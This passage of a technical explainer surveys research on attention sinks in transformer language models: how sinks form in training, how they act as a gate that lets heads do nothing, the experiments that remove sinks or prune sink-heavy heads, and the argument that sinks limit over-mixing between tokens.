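A newly initialised model has no sinks. In Gu and colleagues' models of about 60 million parameters, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. Sinks can take a long time to form fully in larger models. In Peng and colleagues' models of about a billion parameters, the sink rate after 20 billion training tokens was 36% with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion tokens the rates were 77% and 80%, so BOS made the sink form sooner but did not make it stronger.

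Training settings also affect the sink. Smaller learning rates, which make each update smaller, delay the sink and weaken it. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, strengthens it up to a point. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 15% without weight decay and 41% at a setting of 0.5. The rate fell to 6% at 2.0, and the sink vanished at 5.0, but by then the model had also become much worse at prediction. Repeating a small set of training texts instead of using 5 billion different tokens also removed the sink.

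Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that the sink rate depends heavily on head size, falling from 46% with 128 dimensions per head to 4% with 8. They attribute this to small heads having too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from all the others. Adding more heads of the same size made much less difference.

Changing what the model has to predict can move or weaken the sink. When Gu and colleagues trained a model to predict only the text after a five-token prefix, the sink could form on any of the prefix tokens. When Sun and colleagues counted only predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the sink rate fell from 46% to 13%. They connect this drop with the sink's role in short-range attention.

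Sun and colleagues describe the sink rate as a good indicator of healthy training, which holds reasonably well for learning rates and weight decay. But the model trained only on late positions had far fewer sinks than the standard one and predicted just as well. Peng and colleagues also associate higher sink rates with better performance, though among their three standard models with different learning rates, the one with the lowest sink rate, 33%, had the best average score on language tasks.

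### Sinks without massive activations

In an ordinary Llama model, the massive activation comes first and the sink follows. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and treats the sinks as a consequence of the activations. Sun and colleagues tested whether the two must occur together by changing how their 7-billion-parameter models were built and trained. Perplexity in this table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

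| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced with a bounded function of each channel | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 34% | 12,275 |
| Only predictions from position 1,024 onwards counted | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

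Large activations and frequent sinks can each occur without the other. Three of the models have normal or high sink rates with much smaller activations, and the model with the largest activations has the fewest sinks. The model with the bounded function still uses its first token as the sink, but makes that token's key stand out in another way. So sinks in pre-norm models usually form through a massive activation, but they can form without one.

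During training, sinks may cause massive activations rather than the reverse. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that a sink concentrates gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust the model, on a single token. Massive activations would then be a response that keeps these gradients under control. Changing how gradients pass through the value vectors suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. A calculation by Peng and colleagues suggests why large activations would help. If a small update δ changes a vector whose root mean square is r, the normalised vector moves by about δ_⊥ / r, where δ_⊥ is the part of the update at right angles to the vector, so the same update changes the direction of a larger vector less. This account is compatible with the opposite order in a trained model, because what causes a sink in a single pass through the network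 need not be what caused the model to learn it.

### How little depends on the text

Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% of each model's tokens developed massive activations when placed first. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that the models had hardly seen in training. Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 texts without BOS and found that, after two layers, the first token's vector pointed in almost the same direction in all of them.

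The arrows that converge on the first token in an attention graph mostly reflect a match between a constant key and a direction that many queries share. The model learned both before it processed the text. The text can still affect how much attention the sink receives, because each query also depends on its own token and context. A head may give nearly all of its attention to the sink for one word and much less for the next.

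## How a head does nothing by attending to a sink

A token's attention to the sink can control how much a head changes that token. A head in the eighth layer of BERT shows why this is useful. Clark and colleagues found that direct objects in this head attend to their verbs, as "ball" would to "threw", with 87% accuracy, compared with 40% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Most words aren't direct objects, so the head has nothing relevant to add to them. They still have to attend to something, and spreading their attention over the sentence would mix unrelated words into their vectors. Instead, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token.

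Clark and colleagues suggested that this attention works as a no-op. Xiao and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for the first-token sinks of causal models.

### The sink as a gate

Call the sink token 0 and number the other tokens from 1. The head's output for token i is then

o_i = A_i0 v_0 + Σ_{j≥1} A_ij v_j

The weights on the other tokens add up to 1 − A_i0. Dividing each of them by that total gives new weights Ã_ij that add up to one, so the same output is

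o_i = A_i0 v_0 + (1 − A_i0) Σ_{j≥1} Ã_ij v_j

So far this is exact. If v_0 is close to zero, the first term is negligible. The sink leaves the relative weights of the other tokens unchanged, so the output is approximately 1 − A_i0 times the average the head would have produced without a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls the factor 1 − A_i0 an implicit gate.

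Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.045, less than half the length of the other token's contribution of 0.1, even though it gets nine times as much attention. If the two contributions are at right angles, the output has length 0.11. Without the sink, all the attention would go to the other token and the output would have length 1, so the sink makes the output about nine times shorter.

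The head never turns off completely in this example. If the sink's share of attention rises to 0.99, the other token contributes only 0.01, but the sink contributes about 0.05. Most of the output then comes from the sink's value vector, so the head adds nearly the same small vector to every token.

Fu and colleagues also express the gate in terms of the scores before softmax, written z:

1 − A_i0 = σ(log Σ_{j≥1} e^{z_ij} − z_i0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^{−x})

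The gate opens when the other tokens' combined score, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated scores, exceeds the sink's score. For "sleep" in the toy head, the scores were 1.95 for the marker, 0.69 for "cats" and 0 for "sleep" itself. The two words' combined score is log(e^0.69 + e^0) ≈ log 3 ≈ 1.10. Subtracting the marker's score gives −0.85, and σ(−0.85) ≈ 0.3 is the share of attention left for the two words.

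Because the sum has one term per token, the gate tends to open as a text gets longer. The short sink key in the earlier calculation got 93% of the attention against 63 ordinary tokens, but it would get only 11% against 6,300. Barbero and colleagues accept, citing earlier work, that mechanisms of this kind break down in long enough contexts. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found that attention to BOS declines most slowly with text length in the heads that attend to it most.

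### Why the sink's value vector has to be short

A head could produce a near-zero output in other ways. All its value vectors could be short, or long ones could cancel out in the average. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that cancellation is no longer possible once nearly all the attention goes to one token. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens can contribute at most εV between them, which limits how much of the sink's contribution they can cancel:

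‖v_0‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For V = 1 and an output no longer than 0.05, the value vector of a sink with 99% of the attention can be at most about 0.06 long. With 90% of the attention, the limit is about 0.17, because the other tokens can cancel more of the sink's contribution.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on random vectors, in a task that required a no-op for only some tokens. The head had to output zero if a vector pointed to one side of a fixed direction and reproduce the vector otherwise, so a head that was always off would fail. In every run they tested, training produced a sink with a value vector close to zero and never a solution based on cancellation.

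The first token's value vector is also close to zero in the language models with standard attention that Fu and colleagues measured. Massive activations probably make this easy to learn. A few channels dominate the sink's normalised vector, so a head's value matrix needs small entries only for those channels and can still transmit the content of other tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that the value vector shrinks first during training and attention then moves to the token, possibly with some overlap.

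### Attention weighted by what it carries

In the heads that attend to BERT's separators, the separators collect very little from the text. Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the separators' own attention goes to separators. This is evidence against a competing explanation, that separators collect information about a whole passage for other tokens to read.

Clark and colleagues then calculated how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's error in predicting hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradient for that attention becomes very small, so giving a separator slightly more or less attention hardly changes the prediction.

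The gradient with respect to an attention weight A_ij is the dot product of the value vector v_j and the gradient with respect to the head's output. This gradient is small if v_j is short, or if v_j is long but its direction doesn't affect the prediction. The test also measures only the effect of small changes, so it can't show what would happen without the separator.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors directly. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

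‖A_ij f(x_j)‖

Here f(x_j) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the residual stream's dimension. If we leave out the output matrix, the marker in the toy head accounts for 8% of the total for "sleep", close to the 7% found earlier by removing the marker's contribution.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base, using 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The separators, the classification marker, periods and commas still received large attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. For the separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the attention was higher. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification marker, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

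Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's vectors are shorter for common words in general, not just for sinks. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 being the most common) and its vector's length was 0.75, while frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words through their value vectors, and the no-op may be an extreme case of this.

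The measure is also useful outside BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each translated word to its source word in a German-to-English translation model, and weighted lengths gave more accurate matches than attention weights alone. But lengths ignore direction, so two long contributions can both score highly even if they cancel out.

### A head with two modes

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, that works much like an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise it attends to BOS. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the one for BOS was the shortest and the one for the apostrophe was the longest. So the head barely changes a token by default, but makes a large change after an apostrophe.

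This head is in the first layer, so it cannot depend on massive activations from an earlier block. Its BOS key and value come directly from the BOS token's initial vector. This version of the no-op requires only a reliable marker with a constant vector.

The switch can also depend on the type of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B, which attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but has varied attention patterns on computer code. Guo and colleagues also set the output of such heads to zero. According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), doing this to a head that is dormant on Wikipedia text leaves the prediction error there unchanged, though the head may still be active on other types of text.

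### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo's proof that softmax can make a sink necessary uses one task. Each input starts with a BOS token and has a trigger token at a random later position. Every token except BOS contains random numbers as content, and separate entries mark whether it is the trigger. The model has to output the average of all the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

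For a model with one layer, the theorem says that as the largest error approaches zero, attention to BOS must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. The proof starts by supposing the opposite:

1. An ordinary token gives a noticeable share of its attention, say 10%, to another ordinary token z, even though the model's error is tiny.
2. The output there has to be almost zero. By reducing the problem to shorter texts, Ran-Milo shows that z's own contribution has to be almost zero, so the value matrix must map z to almost nothing.
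3. The content is random, so this must happen to many possible tokens. Two of them, z and z′, can be identical except for one entry in which they differ clearly.
4. In the short texts "BOS, z, trigger" and "BOS, z′, trigger", the correct averages at the trigger are different. But the value matrix has erased both z and z′, and the only substantial vector left is the trigger's own, which can't supply the difference.

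The contradiction arises because a token has the same value vector for every token that attends to it, so a head can't erase z for ordinary tokens while keeping it for the trigger. The head has to send the ordinary tokens' attention to BOS instead, because BOS is the only token whose content the trigger's output never depends on.

ReLU attention avoids this problem because it sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one, so a token can attend to nothing. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly and in which the non-trigger tokens don't attend to BOS. The proof for softmax extends to any attention whose weights must add up to at least some fixed positive amount, as long as adding another token never increases the existing weights.

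Trained models behaved as the theorems predict. On texts of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model gave BOS nearly all the attention at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU model solved the task about as well while giving BOS almost none. For softmax models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must occur at some position in at least one layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave BOS almost no attention, while others had strong sinks.

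The theorems cover models with one head per layer, so they don't rule out two heads cancelling each other's output. The task also provides an ideal sink, because BOS has no content and has its own marker entry. How much of language modelling resembles this task has to be measured. The apostrophe head is a good match, but one head is weak evidence about the thousands of others in a large model.

### Removing the sink or only its value

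If a sink matters because it absorbs attention, a model should need its key much more than its value vector. Two kinds of experiment test this. One evicts the sink from memory, which removes both the key and the value vector. The other sets only the value vector to zero, which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. To save memory in long conversations, engineers tried keeping only the most recent ones. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, which means that the model had stopped working. It was 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four.

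The gate formula explains why evicting the sink does so much damage. A_i0 then becomes zero, and every gate opens fully. In the earlier example, the output would grow from length 0.11 to 1. This happens at the same time in every head that was nearly off, and each adds an average that the model never learned to use.

Some models fail less badly. When Xiao and colleagues kept 2,048 tokens in memory for three other models, eviction raised perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B, from 12.1 to 21.6 in Pythia-12B and from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B. These models may rely less on the first tokens, or later tokens may replace them as sinks more easily.

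Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in two Qwen3 models, first in all heads and then only in heads that give the token more than 75% of their attention on average. The table shows the average score on nine tests and the scores on three of them: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

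| Model | Heads with the value set to zero | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 | 74.97 | 87.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | High-sink heads | 70.38 | 75.46 | 76.32 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 64.10 | 50.27 | 61.02 | 87.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 | 78.84 | 82.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | High-sink heads | 67.09 | 79.05 | 79.78 | 81.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 65.90 | 74.67 | 75.76 | 81.73 |

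The results for high-sink heads match the no-op prediction. These heads put most of their attention on the first token, but its contribution makes no measurable difference to the average.

Fu and colleagues describe the loss from zeroing the value in all heads as negligible too, but this is hard to accept for the smaller model, whose MMLU score falls by 25 points. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so the model loses half of its advantage over chance. The average score falls less because the mathematics score hardly changes. The 14-billion-parameter model loses only about 4 points on MMLU.

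The two interventions differ only in the heads that give the first token 75% of their attention or less, so the damage must come from those heads, alone or in combination with the others. In those heads, the first token's value vector affects the result. Each head has its own value matrix, so the same token can contribute almost nothing in one head and still affect the output through another. A low average value-vector length across a model therefore doesn't show that attending to the sink is a no-op in every head.

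#### The same contrast in other models

Fesser and colleagues found a similar contrast in vision transformers, for sinks with very short value vectors. Zeroing such a sink's value, or replacing it with the sink's value from another image, barely changed the model's final description of the image patches. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value vector disrupted that description much more, as did removing attention to the sink. The no-op therefore needs a target that can absorb attention and has a short value vector.

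In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) instead altered the sink's keys in models that process video, sound and text together. They set the largest entry of these keys to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on a set of questions about everyday videos fell from 54% to 49% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 52% to 38% in SALMONN2+. They conclude that the keys carry functional information. The gate gives a simpler explanation: without its usual key, the sink no longer absorbs attention, so heads that should be nearly off add unwanted content.

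### Removing whole heads

If some heads are off nearly all the time, it should be possible to remove them. Sok and colleagues distinguish this from removing the sink, because a model may need its BOS token even if it can do without many of the heads that attend to it. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured MMLU accuracy. Removing a head with high attention to BOS changed accuracy very little. Removing a head with low attention to BOS had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

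Sok and colleagues then removed many high-sink heads at once. With 12.5% of the heads removed, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. Methods that choose which parts of the model to remove by the size of their weights or activations did worse. With 25% of the heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

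Removing heads does more damage by other measures. Removing 25% of the heads raised Llama's perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6, while a competing method with lower test accuracy raised it only to 10.8. In Qwen3-4B, removing 12.5% of the heads cut the GSM8K score from 86% to 32%. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention at the first step of answering MMLU questions. A head can be dormant at that step and still be needed during a long calculation, just as the head Guo and colleagues studied was dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code. Small errors may also build up over the many steps of a written solution.

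Other measures identify removable heads better than attention to the sink does. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 measures of inactivity in 14 models, choosing which heads to switch off separately for each input. While keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, they could switch off an average of 4.6% of heads using attention to the first token and 12.2% using the best other measure for each model. In 8 of the 14 models, the best measure was the average length of a head's output vectors compared with those of other heads in its layer.

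The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, since it takes the best of eleven for each model. The gap is largest in the OLMo-2 models, where first-token attention identified only 0.4% to 2.1% of heads as removable and the best alternative identified 8% to 21%. In one of these models, the 15% of heads selected by first-token attention on MMLU included some that gave the first token only 8% of their attention. Those are hardly sink heads, so the poor result for that model doesn't show that strong sink heads are active.

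However, output length has the advantage of detecting a no-op no matter how the head produces it. For example, a head may divide its attention between BOS and several periods, all with short value vectors. Fu and colleagues account for this with a more general gate, 1 − Σ_{j∈S} A_ij, where S is the set of all tokens that absorb attention and contribute almost nothing. First-token attention is only one term of that sum.

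Yoo and colleagues dispute that high attention to the sink means a head is redundant at all. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on AVHBench, which checks whether sound misleads a model about what is in a video, and the reverse. Heads with similar attention to the sink had opposite effects:

| Layer and head | Average attention to the sink | Change when sound may mislead | Change when video may mislead |
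|---|---|---|---|
| 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.9% | +0.5% |
| 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.3% | +0.9% |
| 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.6% | +0.1% |
| 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.3% | −0.4% |
| 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.6% | −0.1% |
| 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.4% | −0.5% |

Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink's value vector has its own function, as a small bias the head adds to every token. That is possible, but removing a head also removes everything it does when it attends to other tokens. A head that gives the sink 78% of its attention on average could attend to it completely for three quarters of the tokens and hardly at all for the rest, which might be the ones that matter for the answer. The table also covers selected heads on a single benchmark, and most of the changes are small.

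The results of Sok and colleagues and of Yoo and colleagues are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Most high-sink heads may be dispensable on a given test even if a few are important, and we can't identify the important ones from their average attention to the sink. Fu and colleagues' results for high-sink heads suggest that, at least in text models, the important ones matter because of what they do when the gate is open. Zeroing only the sink's value vector in heads such as head 10 of layer 24 would test whether this is also true in Qwen2.5-Omni.

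## How sinks limit mixing between tokens

A head that leaves a token almost unchanged also keeps the other tokens' content out of that token's vector. Barbero and colleagues argue that large models learn sinks for this reason, because attention would otherwise blend the tokens of a text until they became indistinguishable to the model. If they are right, the most heavily attended node in the graph keeps tokens separate, unlike an integration hub, which would combine their content.

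### How averaging makes tokens alike

Lee compares over-mixing to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls at first and end up as a single colour. Suppose three tokens have the values 4, 8 and 12, and each layer replaces every token's value with the plain average over the positions that the causal mask allows. After one layer the values are 4, (4 + 8)/2 = 6 and (4 + 8 + 12)/3 = 8. After another they are 4, 5 and 6. Each layer halves the gaps, so the later values approach the first, which never changes.

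A real transformer adds the average to each token's existing value, so 4, 8 and 12 become 8, 14 and 20. The gaps have grown, but the last value is now 2.5 times the first instead of 3 times, so the tokens are more alike relative to their size. In this simple case, the residual stream slows the blending but doesn't stop it.

The extreme outcome is called *rank collapse*. If the rows of the matrix X^(L) are the vectors of all n tokens after L layers, Barbero and colleagues define it as

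‖X^(L) − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ X^(L)‖_F < Δ

Here 1 is a column of n ones, so every row of the second term is the average row. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and Δ is a small number. Under rank collapse, every token's vector is therefore close to the average vector.

*Representational collapse* concerns long texts instead of deep models. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare a text with the same text after its last token is repeated. They prove that the final vectors of the two last tokens become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. The later paper by Barbero and colleagues writes the condition as

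‖x_n^(L) − x_{n−1}^(L)‖₂ < Δ

where tokens n − 1 and n are the same word. Rank collapse implies this kind of collapse, because two vectors that are both within Δ/2 of the average are within Δ of each other. The reverse doesn't hold.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues also gave Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It started to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one also helped considerably, so the error was not simply a permanent loss of information about the zero.

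### The path bound

One way to measure mixing is to change token i's initial vector slightly and see how far token j's vector has moved after L layers. Barbero and colleagues bound this sensitivity using attention weights. For each layer, let

ā_ab = Σ_h A_ab^(h) + δ_ab

The first term adds up the attention that token a gives token b over all heads h. The second is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise, and stands for the residual stream. (The published theorem divides δ_ab by the number of heads, but its proof gives the version here. With one head they are the same.) The bound is

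‖∂x_j^(L) / ∂x_i^(0)‖ ≤ C^L Σ_paths ā^(L)_{j,k_{L−1}} · … · ā^(1)_{k_1,i}

A path starts at token i, visits one token per layer and ends at token j. Its contribution is the product of the links along it. The constant C limits how much any layer can stretch a vector.

Suppose a model has two layers, each with the toy head's attention weights, and we measure how changing "cats" affects "sleep". If we remove the marker, the remaining weights must still add up to one. "Cats" then attends only to itself, while "sleep" gives 2/3 of its attention to "cats" and 1/3 to itself.

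| Path from "cats" to "sleep" | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in layer 1, stays in layer 2 | 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 | 2/3 × 4/3 = 0.89 |
| Stays in layer 1, moves in layer 2 | 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 |
| Goes through the marker | 0 | – |
| Total | 0.46 | 2.22 |

The marker makes the sum almost five times smaller. It takes weight from the link between the two words, and to a lesser extent from each word's link to itself.

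The path through the marker contributes nothing because the marker can't attend to "cats". A sink later in the text, such as a comma between the two words, could contribute. If the comma put half of its attention on "cats", and "sleep" put 0.7 of its attention on the comma, the path through the comma would add 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The argument that sinks limit mixing is therefore strongest for a sink that attends to none of the text.

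The bound is also only an upper limit, and C^L can be very large in a deep model. Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes its key and therefore how much attention it receives. The bound is more useful for identifying which factors should affect sensitivity than for estimating sensitivity itself. It suggests that models with more layers, more heads or longer training texts have more mixing to control and should form stronger sinks. The higher sink rates of the larger Llama 3.1 models fit this prediction.

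### Changing one word in Gemma

Barbero and colleagues tested how the sink affects Gemma 7B's sensitivity to a small change in the text. They took a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest writer" to "best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same. They compared the tokens' vectors in the two versions, layer by layer. The change spread much further through the text when they left out BOS. The attention maps also became smoother, with weight distributed over more tokens.

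In a second test, they asked Gemma to add up longer and longer lists of numbers and measured how far the final vectors were from their average. The vectors were more spread out with BOS than without it, and the difference grew as the lists got longer. This measure depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so doubling every vector would double the spread without changing the angles between them.

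A more serious problem with both tests is that removing BOS from a model trained to rely on it puts the model outside its training conditions, as the jump in prediction error in Barbero and colleagues' small model shows. The Gemma results are good evidence that BOS limits mixing in the finished model, but much weaker evidence that training produced the sink for this purpose or that a model trained without one would mix too much.

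### Longer training texts

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters from scratch on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training texts but keeping the number of tokens per step fixed. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts. They became much more common as the length increased, then levelled off. All the models reached similar prediction errors.

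This fits the path bound, but Sun and colleagues' larger models do not show the same pattern. The models in this table differ in which text positions counted towards the training error.

| Positions counted in training | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8% |
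| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 6% |

Extending the texts from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the sink rate. Differences in how quickly sinks form may explain part of the disagreement. In the small models, sinks generally developed faster with longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that more training would have strengthened them. Sun and colleagues trained on 20 times as many tokens, which may have given sinks time to form even with short texts.

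The last four rows are harder to explain by over-mixing. Tokens late in a text have the most other tokens to mix with, yet models trained only on late positions have the fewest sinks. The model trained on positions 2,048 to 6,144 learns from as many predictions per text as the standard model and predicts slightly better, but its sink rate is about one eighth as high.

### A bias towards nearby tokens

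Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. They found that, apart from the sink, heads with sinks attend mostly to tokens close to the one being updated. A head that needs only the last few tokens can put its remaining attention on the first token instead of spreading it over distant ones. On this account, sinks come from learning to predict with short contexts, and they are less useful in models trained only on late positions.

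The reason for this isn't obvious, because the word at position 3,000 also depends heavily on the words just before it. Another possible explanation is that the sinks moved to other early positions. Sun and colleagues' sink rate would miss them if it covers only the first position, as Gu and colleagues' usual measure does. When predictions at the first 1,023 positions don't count, the model can use any of those positions as a sink without harming a prediction that does. Gu and colleagues saw the sink spread over a five-token prefix in this way. The very large activations in three of the four late-position models would also fit this explanation. Measuring how much attention every early token receives would test it.

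Sun and colleagues also trained a model with an explicit gate on each channel of the attention output, which reduced the sink rate to 4.5% without raising perplexity. Sinks are therefore not necessary. But a gate can also limit mixing, so ordinary models may still learn sinks to prevent over-mixing.

### Does denser attention make tokens more alike?

The over-mixing argument rests on the assumption that spreading attention over more tokens makes their vectors more similar. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this happens depends on the head's value and output matrices. In the earlier example, suppose the head multiplies each average by −0.5 before adding it. Then 4, 8 and 12 become 2, 5 and 8. The last value is now 4 times the first, up from 3 times, so spreading attention evenly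 has made the tokens less alike.

Súkeník and colleagues derived one condition under which the average cosine similarity between tokens rises as attention becomes more even, and another under which it falls. Of the heads in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, about half met the first condition and few met the second. In Llama-3-8B, the value and output matrices made tokens less alike, but the attention pattern made them more alike by a slightly larger amount. Replacing the pattern with even attention raised the similarity considerably.

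This is better evidence than removing BOS because it uses vectors from an intact model. However, it covers only one attention step, and Súkeník and colleagues scaled each head's output up to the size of the residual stream to represent the combined output of many heads. It supports the claim that denser attention usually makes tokens more alike, but it doesn't show how far they would collapse over a whole model.

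The choice of measure also matters when a sink sends a sizeable fixed signal, because the signal can raise the cosine similarity between tokens without bringing them closer together. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every token leaves the spread around the average unchanged. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are just as far apart but have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

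#### Why not attend to oneself?

A token can also avoid mixing by attending only to itself. Súkeník and colleagues counted heads that put at least 40% of their attention on such self-links. These heads made up 6% of all heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. They still change the token, because its own value vector is rarely zero, but they bring in little from other tokens.

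Súkeník and colleagues suggest that sinks are more common than self-attention, where each token attends to itself, because sinks incur a smaller weight-decay penalty. A sink needs all queries to match one key, while self-attention needs each query to match its own token's key better than any other. In their simplest case, T tokens follow BOS and all are at right angles to each other. The weight-decay penalty on the query and key matrices is then proportional to √(T + 1) for a sink and to T + 1 for self-attention. For 63 tokens after BOS, the penalties are 8 and 64 units. Real tokens share directions, so the exact ratio won't carry over, and self-attention can have the smaller penalty when its update is useful.

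### Compression valleys

In the middle layers of many language models, the matrix of token vectors becomes dominated by very few directions, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect it to sinks through massive activations. They measure compression with the entropy

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j, where p_j = σ_j² / ‖X‖_F²

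The σ_j are the singular values of the token matrix X, so p_j is the share of X's total squared length in the j-th direction. A low H means a few directions account for nearly all of that squared length.

One very long vector is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the BOS vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with BOS. The proof projects every token onto the direction of BOS: BOS contributes M, and the others contribute αR. If BOS has length 1,000 and 99 other tokens have length 10, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. Even with α = 0, a single direction has at least 99% of the total. The entropy is at most about 0.10, compared with a maximum of 4.6 for 100 tokens.

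Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in Llama-3-8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to BOS. The massive activation did not form, the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In this model, the same activation produces both the sink and the valley. This may not be true of every design, because Sun and colleagues' models can form sinks without massive activations.

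Compression in this sense differs from over-mixing, because the entropy in the example would be low even if the 99 ordinary tokens all pointed in different directions. If over-mixing caused the low entropy, removing the sink should make tokens more alike. Removing it instead raised the entropy, mostly because one huge vector was gone. The valley is therefore weak evidence of whether the other tokens have kept their separate content.

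Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models work in three phases. Tokens mix broadly in roughly the first fifth of the layers, sinks then limit mixing until about 85% of the way through, and the last layers make selective, often local, changes. They base this partly on a mixing score, the average entropy of each token's attention weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this score stays below 1 even when causal attention is spread evenly. A low score also doesn't identify a sink, since a head that attends only to the previous token scores low too. The late layers contain many such heads, along with heads in which tokens attend to themselves, so mixing can stay low after the sinks weaken.

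How the first-token sink affects mixing is better established than why models learn it. Removing BOS from the toy model strengthens the paths between the words, and in Gemma a change to one word spreads further without BOS. If BOS were an integration hub, removing it should instead cut paths between other nodes.

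## What the first token sends to the others

A first-position sink that limits mixing can still send its own information to every token that attends to it. That information depends on what the sink's vector contains. In a causal model, we can infer most of the vector's contents from the mask, without running an experiment.

### What the causal mask rules out

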